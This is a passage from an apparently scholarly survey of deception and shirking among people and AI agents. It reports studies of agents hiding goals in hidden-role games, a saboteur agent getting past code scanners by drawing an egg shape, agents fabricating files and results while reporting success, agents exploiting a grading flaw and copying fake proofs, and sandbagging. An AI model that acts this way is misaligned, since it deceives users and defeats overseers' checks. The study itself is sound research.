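Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on fifty problems from video-game maps, each with three decoy destinations. The shortest routes averaged 215.9 in length. Visiting a decoy first raised this to 375.2, an increase of 74%. Another strategy avoided every square where the true destination would look the most likely. Its routes averaged 248.7, 15% longer than the shortest, and hid the destination at every point the researchers checked before hiding it became impossible. A traveller that plans its route this way can therefore mislead an observer with a fairly small detour.

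These results assume a naive observer, who does not expect deception. A person who saw the van drive past the museum would rule the museum out immediately, with almost eight minutes of the journey left. A program that uses only the van's starting point and current position would keep rating the museum the most likely destination for another four minutes. Against a human observer, the museum route is therefore slower and less effective than the route up the middle.

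Going up the middle can also hide the van's destination from an observer who knows its habits, but only if vans bound for the museum go the same way. The two types then pool, as in Mara's case when allies and rivals make the same statement. If only vans bound for the bank go up the middle, the observer can identify them by their route. Masters and Sardina describe an experiment by Root and colleagues that used pooling deliberately. Drones scouting a ground route also flew over every other road that could carry military traffic, so the defender could not learn from their flights which road the ground force would use.

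Cao and colleagues tested deceptive routes against an observer that learns. An agent made 400 trips on a grid with five possible destinations. On each trip, the observer, a neural network, saw roughly the first half of the route, guessed the destination, and then learned the answer. Fixed deceptive routes worked well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest travellers, but they lost their effect as it gained experience. An agent that adjusted its route after every trip also lagged behind the observer, because it was always responding to what the observer had already learned. Cao and colleagues trained another agent to anticipate how the observer would change. This agent hid its destination best, though its routes were slightly longer.

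In a version where pirates chased the agents towards the destination that the observer thought most likely, they caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, although they caught the anticipating agent least. The setup favoured the agents because they could see the observer's exact probabilities after each trip, whereas a real traveller would rarely know how well its deception had worked.

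### Early programs that learned to mislead

Unlike the path planners, which were built to deceive, agents can also develop misleading behaviour that nobody designed. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred simulated robots over 500 generations, starting from random controllers. Ten robots at a time searched an arena for food. The food and a poison source both glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only at close range. Any robot could emit blue light without penalty. Only eight robots could feed at once, so attracting others to the food increased competition.

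Genetically identical robots evolved honest signals, emitting light near the food in some populations and near the poison in others. When the robots in a group were unrelated and each was selected on its own performance, they tended, in all twenty repetitions, to emit light far from the food. In seventeen of those repetitions, the robots were still attracted to blue light, and the groups found less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

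Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random and gathered near the food, which made that area the brightest. Robots that moved towards blue light did better, so this gave an advantage to robots that flashed elsewhere. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, which fits this explanation. The robots' controllers had only thirty adjustable connections, so misleading a competitor does not require a sophisticated model of what it believes.

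*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes agents that were rewarded for influencing beliefs. In their game, four blue soldiers try to carry a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts wood. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The soldiers can't send messages, so they have to judge one another by how they move and shoot.

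The researchers gave red a bonus for actions that would make others less likely to think it was red. They called this Bayesian belief manipulation. For each action, the training program estimates a ratio:

*ρ* = (how often a red player would take this action) ÷ (how often a player of unknown role would take it, given what the observer now believes)

By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability that the player is red is the old one multiplied by *ρ*. The bonus is −log *ρ*, which is positive if the action lowers that probability and negative if it raises it.

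Suppose a blue soldier thinks an unknown player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. The player walks towards the trees, which greens do 60% of the time in this situation and reds and blues do 10% of the time. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2, so *ρ* is 0.5. The soldier's probability that the player is red falls to 0.1, and if the player is in fact red, it earns a bonus of about 0.69. If the soldier were already certain that the player was red, *ρ* would be 1 and the player would earn no bonus for pretending.

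The calculation uses red's estimate of what blue believes about red, including what blue thinks red can see. Shooting towards the general is incriminating only if blue knows the general is there.

Blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617 when they trained against red players with the bonus, and 0.707 against red players without it. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who knew only the number of soldiers on each team would have scored 0.659, and conclude that blue's observations left it worse off than no observations would have. That conclusion is uncertain because they trained only four groups of agents in each condition, and the margin of error on the 0.617 figure is 0.08. The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale from −10 for a loss to +10 for a win, so red still lost most of its games.

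Without the bonus, red did not learn to disguise its role. The researchers suggest that disguise was either less useful than they had expected or too hard to discover. The green soldiers, who got no bonus, did learn to disguise theirs, perhaps because red players were imitating them and blue had become hostile to anyone who looked green.

### Language models in hidden-role games

In more recent experiments, language models play similar games in which they can talk to each other. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. In each game, four to eight agents running on Llama 3.2 (Meta, 2024) moved around a map. Most were crewmates, who won by finishing their tasks or voting out every impostor. Impostors won by killing crewmates until the two sides were equal in number. When someone found a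 body or called a meeting, every surviving agent spoke three times and then voted.

Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to sort the agents' statements by type of deception. Gemini classed 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. The researchers conclude that the models tend to mislead through ambiguity rather than outright lies, possibly because safety training discourages false statements.

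A simpler explanation for the low rate of lying is that the agents rarely asserted facts, so they had few chances to state false ones. In a separate analysis, about 98% of statements were proposals or requests, such as suggesting which room to check next. Only 1.7% of impostors' statements and 0.5% of crewmates' asserted a fact. The published categories also include no option for honest statements, and the study reports equivocation by crewmates as well as impostors. The 91.2% may therefore include a lot of ordinary vagueness.

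Impostors won more often than crewmates, but no form of deception predicted who would win. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. The increase may only reflect the extra meetings, since every ejection requires one.

Impostors may also win because the other players are poor at finding them. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a study of the similar game Werewolf, the hidden werewolves won more often than the villagers whichever model was playing. The best agent identified players' roles correctly only 32.6% of the time. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao with Mafia, in which agents identified hidden enemies better when everyone spoke simultaneously than when nobody spoke. Most of this benefit disappeared when agents spoke in turn. In games with seventy players,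 agents that read eight statements a day did worse than agents that read none.

Most of these games test only what agents say. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a three-dimensional version of Among Us in which agents can also mislead one another by how they move.

### Saboteurs in the AI Village

The AI Village is a public project in which language-model agents, each with its own computer and a persistent memory, share a group chat. In March 2026, its organisers asked twelve agents to build a role-playing game together. As Tekofsky describes in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, each agent secretly rolled a die every morning, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. This gives two saboteurs a day on average. A saboteur had to get a reference to an egg into the game without the others noticing. The agents could hold up to four meetings a day to vote out suspects.

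Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both succeeded on their second attempt. The team had written programs to scan new code for egg-related words, and Opus 4.6 got past them by drawing an egg-like shape. The team caught four other saboteurs. One, GPT-5.1, had planned to write the team's scanning procedure so that it could get an egg through later, but it backed out.

The team also removed an innocent agent, GPT-5, which had been quiet because of technical problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to see the word "EGG" in the blank spaces of one of its scripts. The others then voted unanimously to remove GPT-5. An agent's removal is therefore weak evidence that it was bad at hiding its goals.

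The game was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. The die gave agents unequal numbers of attempts, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 never became saboteurs. The agents also reported their own rolls, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made one up.

### What assigned roles can measure

In all these games, the agents' hidden goals come from the rules. *Game Arena* (2026), which compares models by having them play Werewolf, tells them to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival. The AI Village organisers told any saboteur to "make sure to hide this from the other agents" in their opening message, published by AI Digest (2026). Such experiments can show how skilfully a model hides a goal from particular opponents, but not how likely it is to adopt a hidden goal by itself or to hide one unprompted.

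The survey *AI Deception* attributes deception to incentive, capability and trigger. Hidden-role games provide the incentive and the trigger, so they mainly test capability. They can mismeasure it if a model isn't trying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage the game when it first rolled a 1 and became a saboteur. It called this an ethical decision, though Tekofsky suspects that it mainly wanted to avoid being voted out. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day, but both models went along with the role when they became saboteurs again. It is hard to judge the models' skill from their first refusals, or to predict from their later cooperation whether they would sabotage a real project.

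Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was willing to sabotage the game but announced its plan in the group chat. A model that scores badly at concealment could therefore still be inclined to try it. To measure that inclination, researchers would have to give an agent an ordinary job and a reason to hide something, without telling it to hide anything. Yadav and colleagues came closer to this with their o3 agents, which withheld information without being told to.

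## Hidden effort and false reports of work

Theo skipped twelve of his twenty payment service files and then told Mara that he had read them all. These were two separate choices. He could have skipped the files and admitted it. He could also have worked hard and still made a false report, for example if he had spent all week trying to open the encryption files, failed, and then invented findings for them.

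Shirking and false reporting have different causes. An agent shirks because effort is a burden and others receive much of the benefit. It misreports its work because an honest report would leave it worse off or, for some programs, perhaps because training has favoured answers that look complete. Economists have had a precise theory of shirking in teams since 1982. Much of the evidence on false reports comes from recent experiments in which researchers gave language-model agents ordinary jobs without telling them to hide anything.

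### Holmström's partnership

Moral hazard is the incentive to work less when effort is burdensome, others can't see it, and they get most of the benefit. Bengt Holmström analysed its effect on teams in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In a two-person version of his model, Mara and Theo are partners in a firm that earns the sum of their efforts, and they split the earnings equally. An effort of *e* costs the partner who makes it *e*²/2, so each extra bit of effort is harder than the last.

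If Mara supplies *m* and Theo supplies *t*, Theo's payoff is

½ × (*m* + *t*) − *t*²/2

A little more effort from Theo earns him half of what it adds to the firm, and it costs him *t* times the amount he adds. He therefore stops at *t* = 0.5. The two of them together gain the full value of the extra effort, so they would do best if he went on to *t* = 1. The same applies to Mara.

| | Theo supplies 1 | Theo supplies 0.5 |
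|---|---|---|
| **Mara supplies 1** | Both net 0.5 | Mara nets 0.25, Theo 0.625 |
| **Mara supplies 0.5** | Mara nets 0.625, Theo 0.25 | Both net 0.375 |

Whatever Mara does, Theo gains 0.125 by supplying 0.5 units of effort instead of 1. Both reason this way, so each ends up with 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both supplied 1. Larger teams do worse. Ten equal partners would each supply 0.1 and net 0.095, although they could also have had 0.5 each.

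Dividing the money differently, such as by paying a bonus for reaching a target, doesn't solve the problem. Holmström showed that no rule generally produces full effort if it depends only on the total and pays out exactly what the team earns. Suppose both partners supply 1 and the firm earns 2. If Theo cut his effort by *d*, he would save himself *d* − *d*²/2. To deter him, the rule must reduce his share by at least that much when earnings fall to 2 − *d*. But earnings would fall to the same level if Mara cut her effort instead, so the rule must reduce her share by at least as much. Together they must lose at least 2*d* − *d*², which for any *d* below 1 is more than the *d* the firm has lost. If *d* is 0.5, for example, they must lose at least 0.75 when the firm has lost only 0.5, and the remaining 0.25 has to go to somebody else.

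One solution is for Mara and Theo to agree to give all their earnings to an outsider whenever the total falls below 2. If Mara supplies 1, Theo then nets 0.5 by also supplying 1 and at best nothing by supplying less. But a little bad luck would cost them all their earnings, and the outsider would profit from their failure. Theo would also supply nothing if he expected Mara to supply nothing.

Monitoring can also help, but only if it reveals more than joint output does. Suppose the firm earns 1.5, and both partners claim to have supplied 1. A manager who sees only the total can tell that somebody's claim is false, but not whose. Mara can work out Theo's effort by subtracting her own from the total, but she can't prove it to the manager. With a third partner, she would learn only the other two's combined effort. If earnings also depended on luck, as in Arrow's account of hidden action, she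 could not be certain even about Theo alone. Paying the partners according to their reported effort would not help, since each would claim full effort.

### Language models that can pay to help

Malenfant turned Holmström's problem into a text game for language models, the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. In the basic version, each of two agents chooses from a short list of options with visible scores, and one option is secretly unsafe. If the options score 13, 8, 6 and 2 and the 13 is unsafe, the agent should choose the 8. Only its partner can find out which option is unsafe. To do so, the partner must pay a fee and give up the small reward it would get for answering an easy question. It can then post an anonymous warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

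To isolate the incentive to help, Malenfant first gave each model a scripted partner. The model's help would guarantee success, and its refusal would guarantee failure. Success was worth 1 to the pair, and the model received a stated share of this. The easy question was worth 0.35 to the model. A model that cared only about its own payoff would therefore help when

its share of the benefit > 0.35 + the fee

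With a fee of 0.10, an agent should help only if it receives more than 45% of the benefit. The pair as a whole gained from help at every fee tested, because even at the highest fee, 0.40, the total cost was 0.75, less than the benefit.

Each of five models made 3,015 choices across 67 combinations of share and fee.

| Model | Helped when it stood to lose 0.05 | Helped when it stood to gain 0.05 | Helped across all choices where helping was a loss |
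|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100% | 97.9% |

Sol, Nemotron and Opus began to help in more than half of cases at a share close to the predicted threshold, with average differences of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030 respectively. Muse and Fable helped more than half the time in every combination, so they had no switching point to compare.

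The models that helped at their own expense understood the payoffs, since every model answered at least 99.7% of questions about them correctly. Fable typically noted that it would earn slightly more by not helping, but helped anyway because the gain was too small to justify letting its partner make an unsafe choice. Opus was less consistent. It usually did not help when helping would have reduced its reward by only 0.05, but it helped in nearly half of all choices where helping meant a loss, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. The word "unsafe" may explain some of this behavior, since developers train models to avoid causing harm. It is unclear whether the same models would help as much if their partner only needed a tedious task done, such as reading twelve files.

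Fable was much less helpful without the scripted partner. With equal shares and a fee of 0.10 for helping, it helped only 26.7% of the time and kept its own reward 71.1% of the time. Under the same conditions, Opus helped 90% of the time and Sol always did. Doubt about the partner, which the scripted test had removed, could account for Fable's choice. An agent that helps earns 0.55 if its partner also helps and loses 0.10 if it doesn't, while an agent that keeps its own reward gets 0.50 or 0.35, respectively. An agent should therefore help only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will too.

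When the fee was between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would gain if both helped, but each could do better by leaving the work to the other, as in Holmström's partnership. At fees of 0.20 and 0.25, Sol helped about 80% of the time and Opus about 55%, which is more than self-interest predicts. But Opus's willingness to help fell as the team grew, from 90% in pairs to 14.7% in groups of ten at the standard fee of 0.10. A single refusal makes the team fail, and in a larger group each agent has more reason to doubt that all the others will do their part.

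The game measures shirking, not false claims, because no agent has to tell anyone whether it paid for the check. It does show how little success can reveal about effort. Malenfant used a program to rewrite the models' instructions to seek higher scores. With its new instructions, Muse succeeded in every game while paying for a check only 0.3% of the time. It had learned that the option with the highest score was always the unsafe one. Muse's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Someone who saw only the original success rate could have believed that Muse was checking carefully.

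### Reports that conceal failure

Subordinates in human organisations sometimes hide bad news from their superiors, which researchers call upward deception. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same behaviour in language-model agents. The paper counts an agent as deceptive if its final report suggests that it completed the task but its action log shows that it didn't. Like Sobel's definition, this one does not require an intention to deceive.

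The researchers gave eleven models 200 tasks that the models could not complete as asked, usually because a tool was broken or a file was missing. They counted an agent as honest if it mentioned the problem, disclosed where its answer came from, or left any hint that it had made up the material.

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file it needs | Answers without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
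| The file lacks the information | Answers without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | Does not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
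| The file to download does not exist | Does not report the failed download | 58.4% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

The average in the last row comes from the eleven individual rates, which don't quite match the published average of 60.7%.

These agents failed because they could not do what the user had asked, not because they were shirking, and some did extra work to hide the failure. When asked to download a document, agents invented one in 22% of cases where they had no tool for downloading it and in about 45% of cases where it did not exist. Some wrote a fake medical record or policy report, saved it under the name the user had requested, and then analysed it as though it were real. A larger budget or more pay for effort would not have prevented these fabrications.

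In some logs, the agents seem to have noticed the problem. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is stronger evidence of deception than a wrong answer alone, because the agent had just recorded something that contradicted its report. Most published figures, however, are based only on comparing the report with what happened, so they don't distinguish deliberate concealment from carelessness.

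The form of the request also affected what the agents reported. Many tasks required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a broken tool. Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the more deceptive models. The rate at which the models concealed reading problems fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Some of the original concealment therefore occurred because agents followed the explicit format instruction more closely than the unstated expectation that they would report problems.

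Telling the agents directly not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but even then the three models concealed between 25% and 50% of problems. When the download was their only task, the agents were somewhat more likely to admit that it had failed, but no less likely to invent the file.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards helpful, complete-looking answers more strongly than it rewards admitting a failure. They also point out that an agent sees an error message as another line of text, with no penalty attached. Neither explanation requires the agent to want anything for itself. GPT-5's results partly support the idea that training matters. OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception, and when a file did not exist, it always said so or labelled its substitute as artificial. But it still concealed 62.5% of failures to open a file. GPT-5 also judged all the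 answers in the study, including its own.

The problem also occurs when the task is possible. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, the models could have opened the files they skipped. They often both did less work and gave a misleading report, as Theo did.

### Reports under pressure

An agent that reports to the same supervisor over many tasks might be more careful, because one false report could make the supervisor doubt the next. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Simulating and Understanding Deceptive Behaviors in Long-Horizon Interactions*. One agent worked through fourteen linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from estimating market size to planning a product launch. A second agent supervised it, gave feedback on up to three attempts at each task, and kept a running score of how much it trusted the worker. Random events made the work harder. In a mild version of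 one event, part of a customer survey was missing, and in the most severe, all the research results were lost.

After each run, another model read the whole exchange and marked the worker's deceptive responses. The share of responses it marked, averaged over twenty runs, ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the marked responses contained invented information rather than omissions or evasions. But when a task was missing important facts, the two models the researchers examined more closely used evasion and omission more often.

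For both of those models, deception increased as events became more stressful, but for GPT-4o it then fell at the most severe level. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often stated at this level that it should be honest and reliable, which it did not do at lower levels. A crisis may have looked more like a test of ethics than an ordinary deadline did.

Supervisors trusted workers with higher deception rates less, but this does not show that they caught those workers lying. They were also less satisfied with these workers' output and less comfortable working with them, and poor work could have lowered all three scores. The deception rates depend on the judgement of one model, which had to infer from the exchange whether a worker had made something up. An invented market figure might be a deliberate lie or a confabulation like those seen among the agents in the shared settlement.

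### Fake proofs that spread

False reports can also spread when agents learn from each other's work. In a September 2026 case study, Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They could exchange messages, post on a public board, and study a shared library that automatically published each accepted proof. The researchers instructed them not to cheat and warned that any attempt would earn no credit.

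The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agents genuinely solved 37 of the problems in just under an hour. Then one agent, stuck on a problem, found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass off an unproved conjecture as proved. The fake proofs appeared in the library alongside the real ones, and agents looking there for useful techniques worked out the trick and copied it. Twenty-seven minutes later, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

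| Response | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated without hesitation | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
| Objected or reported the cheating | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

All the agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them must come from the personalities the researchers assigned them, what each happened to see, and chance. The agents that changed their minds had a reason to, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted an accepted proof first, and an honest agent lost its chance of credit while others cheated. One agent saw that nobody was punishing the cheats and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

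Each agent received credit for its own proofs, so this team did not have Holmström's problem. But agents received credit for any submission that passed the grader, even if it proved nothing. Once an agent could pass without doing the mathematics, individual rewards gave it a reason to submit false reports faster than its rivals could submit honest ones.

More agents objected to the cheating than took part in it, though nobody had asked them to police one another. One audited the library and warned three others that they had been studying fakes. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report, and left the simulation. Others organised a boycott or demanded that the cheats lose their credit. They could do this because they could inspect the proofs, whereas Mara can't inspect Theo's effort. Their complaints changed nothing during the run,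 because no one was monitoring the feedback channel.

The DeepMind researchers argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because agents would look for the next flaw. They compare the shared library to a common pasture or fishery and recommend rules that its users help make, with penalties that increase for repeated offences. Cutting off communication would have slowed the spread of the trick, but it would also have prevented the audit. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The exact shares probably depend on the design, especially the race to claim each problem and a warning that nobody enforced.

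### Paying for quality

Customers who buy work from AI agents face a version of Mara's problem, because they usually can't see which model an agent used or how long it worked. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that the usual ways of charging make this worse. Sellers who charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, gain by making the agent wordy, while those who charge a flat subscription gain by using a cheaper model or less computing.

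As preliminary evidence, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to a change that let the model decide how long to think and to a mid-range default effort setting. This shows that a company has reasons to economise on effort, but not that the program itself would rather do less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that they partly treat agents and the companies that provide them as one.

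A customer could instead pay for the quality of the result. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out how much to pay when the agent secretly chooses both a model and the number of tokens to spend. In their model, accuracy rises with the number of tokens *x*, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling *M*:

accuracy = *M* × (1 − e^(−*rx*))

Here *r* is how quickly the model approaches its ceiling. The agent receives a share *s* of the value of the result and pays *c* for each token. It stops when one more token would cost as much as its share of the improvement, which happens when *sMr*e^(−*rx*) = *c*. Putting this back into the first formula gives

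accuracy = *M* × (1 − *τ*/*s*), where *τ* = *c*/(*Mr*)

The number *τ* is the smallest share at which the agent would use the model. The customer keeps 1 − *s* of the value, and for a single model the customer keeps the most value when *s* is the square root of *τ*.

Suppose an agent can use a cheap model with a ceiling of 40% accuracy and a *τ* of 0.01, or a better one with a ceiling of 90% and a *τ* of 0.04. If the customer offers 10% of the value, the agent uses the cheap model and reaches 36% accuracy. It switches to the better model when its share passes about 12.7%, and accuracy jumps from 37% to 62%. The customer does best by offering 20%, which produces 72% accuracy. A small increase in pay can therefore raise accuracy sharply if it takes the agent past the switching point, but otherwise it doesn't change which model the agent uses.

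Even under the best offer, the agent stops too early because, like Theo in the partnership, it receives only part of the value its effort creates. If it received the whole value of the result, it would use enough tokens to reach 86% accuracy, but the customer would be left with nothing.

Sreenivas and Larson estimated these curves for six pairs of open models on two sets of test questions. They then let two simple learning programs, one acting as the customer and the other as the agent, find their strategies by trial and error. Both ended up close to the predictions, so the two sides could find the contract without working through the mathematics. However, the program acting as the agent was built to pursue its payoff, so the result does not show that a language model would work harder for a larger share.

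Malenfant's results suggest the response would depend on the model. Sol and Nemotron switched from never helping to almost always helping when offered a larger share of the benefit, but Fable helped at almost any share. In practice, the payment goes to the company that runs the agent, so a contract is more likely to affect which model the company uses than how the model behaves once it starts work.

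The contract also assumes that the customer can see how good the work is and knows what the tokens cost the agent. Seeing the quality may be the harder requirement, because checking work is expensive and often unreliable. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues that tried to reduce checking. The customer paid 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it, and 47 cents for a short answer that did well when compared with one from a stronger model. In calculations based on data from three older models, this left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract. But the seller's only hidden choice in the experiment was which model to use. A seller that could also pad its answers might collect the 3 cents for poor work.

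If the customer has to rely on the agent's own account of the work, paying for quality gives the agent a reason to exaggerate. Mara would then pay Theo more for falsely reporting twenty files than for admitting to eight.

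## Misstated ability and confidence

Agents overstate their ability when they want to win work or trust, and understate it when they want to avoid unwanted work, lower expectations, or lull a rival into trying less hard. For example, Theo hasn't told Mara how little he understands encryption, because she might think less of him and give the files to someone else. If he understood it well but found it tedious, he might claim to be hopeless at it.

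### Looking worse than one is

*Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) reviews research on people who try to look bad. In simulated-job experiments by Robin Kowalski and Mark Leary, participants presented themselves less favourably when seeming well adjusted would have got them an unpleasant assignment. Thomas Becker and Scott Martin studied 162 people's accounts of such behaviour at real jobs. The behaviour included working below one's ability, withdrawing and showing a bad attitude, sometimes to avoid a transfer, a promotion or particular colleagues. These accounts show that people do this, but not how often.

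Lowering expectations can be useful even when there is no task to avoid. *Sandbagging as a Self-Presentational Strategy* (Gibson and Sachau, 2000) introduced a questionnaire to measure how inclined people are to understate their ability. People with high scores predicted worse results for themselves when they were under greater pressure to perform. They also made lower predictions to an evaluator, but only if the evaluator knew nothing about their past performance. *Sandbagging in Competition* (Gibson, Sachau and colleagues, 2002) found that high scorers understated their ability more when they were the favourites to win.

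Shepperd and Socherman (1997), in *On the Manipulative Behavior of Low Machiavellians*, studied people who feign weakness so that an opponent will relax. They first asked 198 students to imagine games against an equally skilled opponent and to rate how hard each side would play from 1 to 9, where 5 meant as hard as usual. The students said they would play at 5.2 against a tennis opponent with an apparent disadvantage, such as a poor racquet, and at 6.9 against one with an apparent advantage. They expected opponents to respond to them in the same way. Since even the lower ratings were above 5, looking weak may only stop an opponent from trying harder than usual.

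In a second experiment, 66 men took ten short practice tests and chose three of their scores to show to another man before a final test. The men differed in whether they expected to compete with him and in how sure they were of doing better than him. Among men who scored low on a questionnaire about willingness to manipulate others, those who were competing and unsure of winning showed worse scores. Men who scored high on the questionnaire preferred to look strong. Shepperd and Socherman had predicted this, because manipulative people tend to be domineering and dislike appearing weak. There were only about eight men in each combination of conditions. All the scores the men showed were genuine, so those who hid their best ones misled by selection, as in paltering.

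People sometimes make failure more likely to look more able. A student who stays out late before an exam has an excuse if she fails and looks brilliant if she passes. The Harvard Gazette's *Cracking the code of why, when some choose to self-handicap* (2025) describes a mathematical model by the psychologist Yang Xiang and her co-authors. They argue that self-handicapping can be rational for anyone in the right situation and isn't just a personality trait.

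Suppose half of students are able. After a good night's sleep, able students pass 90% of the time and the others 30%. After a late night, those rates fall to 50% and 10%.

| | Belief that she is able if she passes | Belief that she is able if she fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good night's sleep | 75% | 12.5% |
| Late night | 83% | 36% |

The late night improves her standing after either result, but it also makes the worse result more likely. Averaged over both results, a less able student's standing rises from 31% to 40%, while an able student's falls from 69% to 60%. An observer who realizes this will treat the late night itself as a sign of low ability, so the trick works best on observers who don't consider why she stayed out.

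### Tanking to get a better match

Bailey uses "tanking" to mean making oneself less attractive to particular partners to end up with a better one. He studies it in deferred acceptance, a procedure for matching students with schools, or doctors with hospitals. Each student applies to her favourite school. Each school holds on to the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. The process repeats until no school rejects anyone.

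Suppose two schools, North and South, have one place each. Ana prefers North and Ben prefers South, but North would rather have Ben and South would rather have Ana. If everyone behaves naturally, Ana applies to North and Ben to South, and both get in. But suppose North makes such a bad impression when it interviews Ana that she now prefers South. Both students apply to South, which keeps Ana and rejects Ben. Ben then applies to North and gets in. Both schools now have the student they preferred, while each student is at the school that was originally their second choice.

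North never lied about which student it preferred. Switching Ana and Ben on its list would have changed nothing, because each school received only one application. North could also have got Ben by declaring Ana unacceptable. A matching is stable if no student and school both prefer each other to their current partners. Bailey proves more generally that if a school puts off everyone it ranks below some student it could have in a stable matching, the set of stable matchings shrinks exactly as it would if the school declared them all unacceptable. A rule against false lists or refusals would not stop a school from putting students off.

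Students have no reason to tank under this procedure, because as the applicants they already get the best partners they could have in any stable matching. But whenever more than one stable matching exists, some school can gain by tanking. If a school can put off any students it chooses, it can even produce a matching in which some student and school would have preferred each other to their assigned partners, judging by the students' original rankings.

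These results assume that the school knows everyone's rankings, which is rarely true. Doctors applying for hospital training posts in the United States say that the interview day affects how they rank programmes, so hospitals have an opportunity to influence those rankings. Bailey cites no evidence that they deliberately do so.

AI models can also underperform on purpose. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) notes that developers can prompt or train models to do badly in selected tests of dangerous abilities, though this doesn't show how often models would choose to do so.

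### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* is mainly about an agent that misstates how likely it is to succeed. Suppose Mara has two jobs, one after the other, and finishing each is worth $100 to her. She can do a job herself, which always works but costs her $50 in effort, or pay an AI agent $10 to try. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy jobs and 15% of hard ones. It can tell which kind a job is, and it reports either high or low confidence. Delegating is worth $75 to her on average for an easy job and $5 for a hard one, compared with $50 for doing the job herself. She therefore wants to delegate whenever the chance of success is above 60%.

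The agent collects its $10 whether or not it succeeds. An honest agent always reports what it sees, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. Able agents find 80% of jobs easy, and less able agents find 20% easy. Mara updates her beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability by Bayes' rule. She finds out whether the agent can do a job only if she delegates it.

Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium. If Mara believed all agents were honest, she would take every high report to mean an easy job and blame any failure on bad luck, since 15% of easy jobs fail. A strategic agent with a hard job could then report high confidence, take the $10, and lose no trust if it failed.

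Mara may still delegate if she knows that strategic agents always report high confidence. Suppose she thinks that half of all agents are honest and, independently, that half are able. Out of 100 jobs, 50 are easy on average, and all of these get a high report. So do the 25 hard jobs that go to strategic agents. The chance of success after a high report is

(50 × 0.85 + 25 × 0.15) ÷ 75 = 61.7%

This is just above 60%, so she delegates.

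### When a good reputation makes bluffing safe

An agent that bluffs on the first job risks losing the fee for the second. With the beliefs above, a single failure lowers Mara's belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%. The chance of success after another high report falls to 45%, so she does the second job herself.

But suppose she had started out 90% sure that the agent was honest and 90% sure that it was able. Because she trusted it more, she would more readily blame a failure on bad luck. Her belief in its honesty would fall only to 75%, and after another high report she would still put the chance of success at 78%. She would delegate again, so the agent could safely bluff on every hard job.

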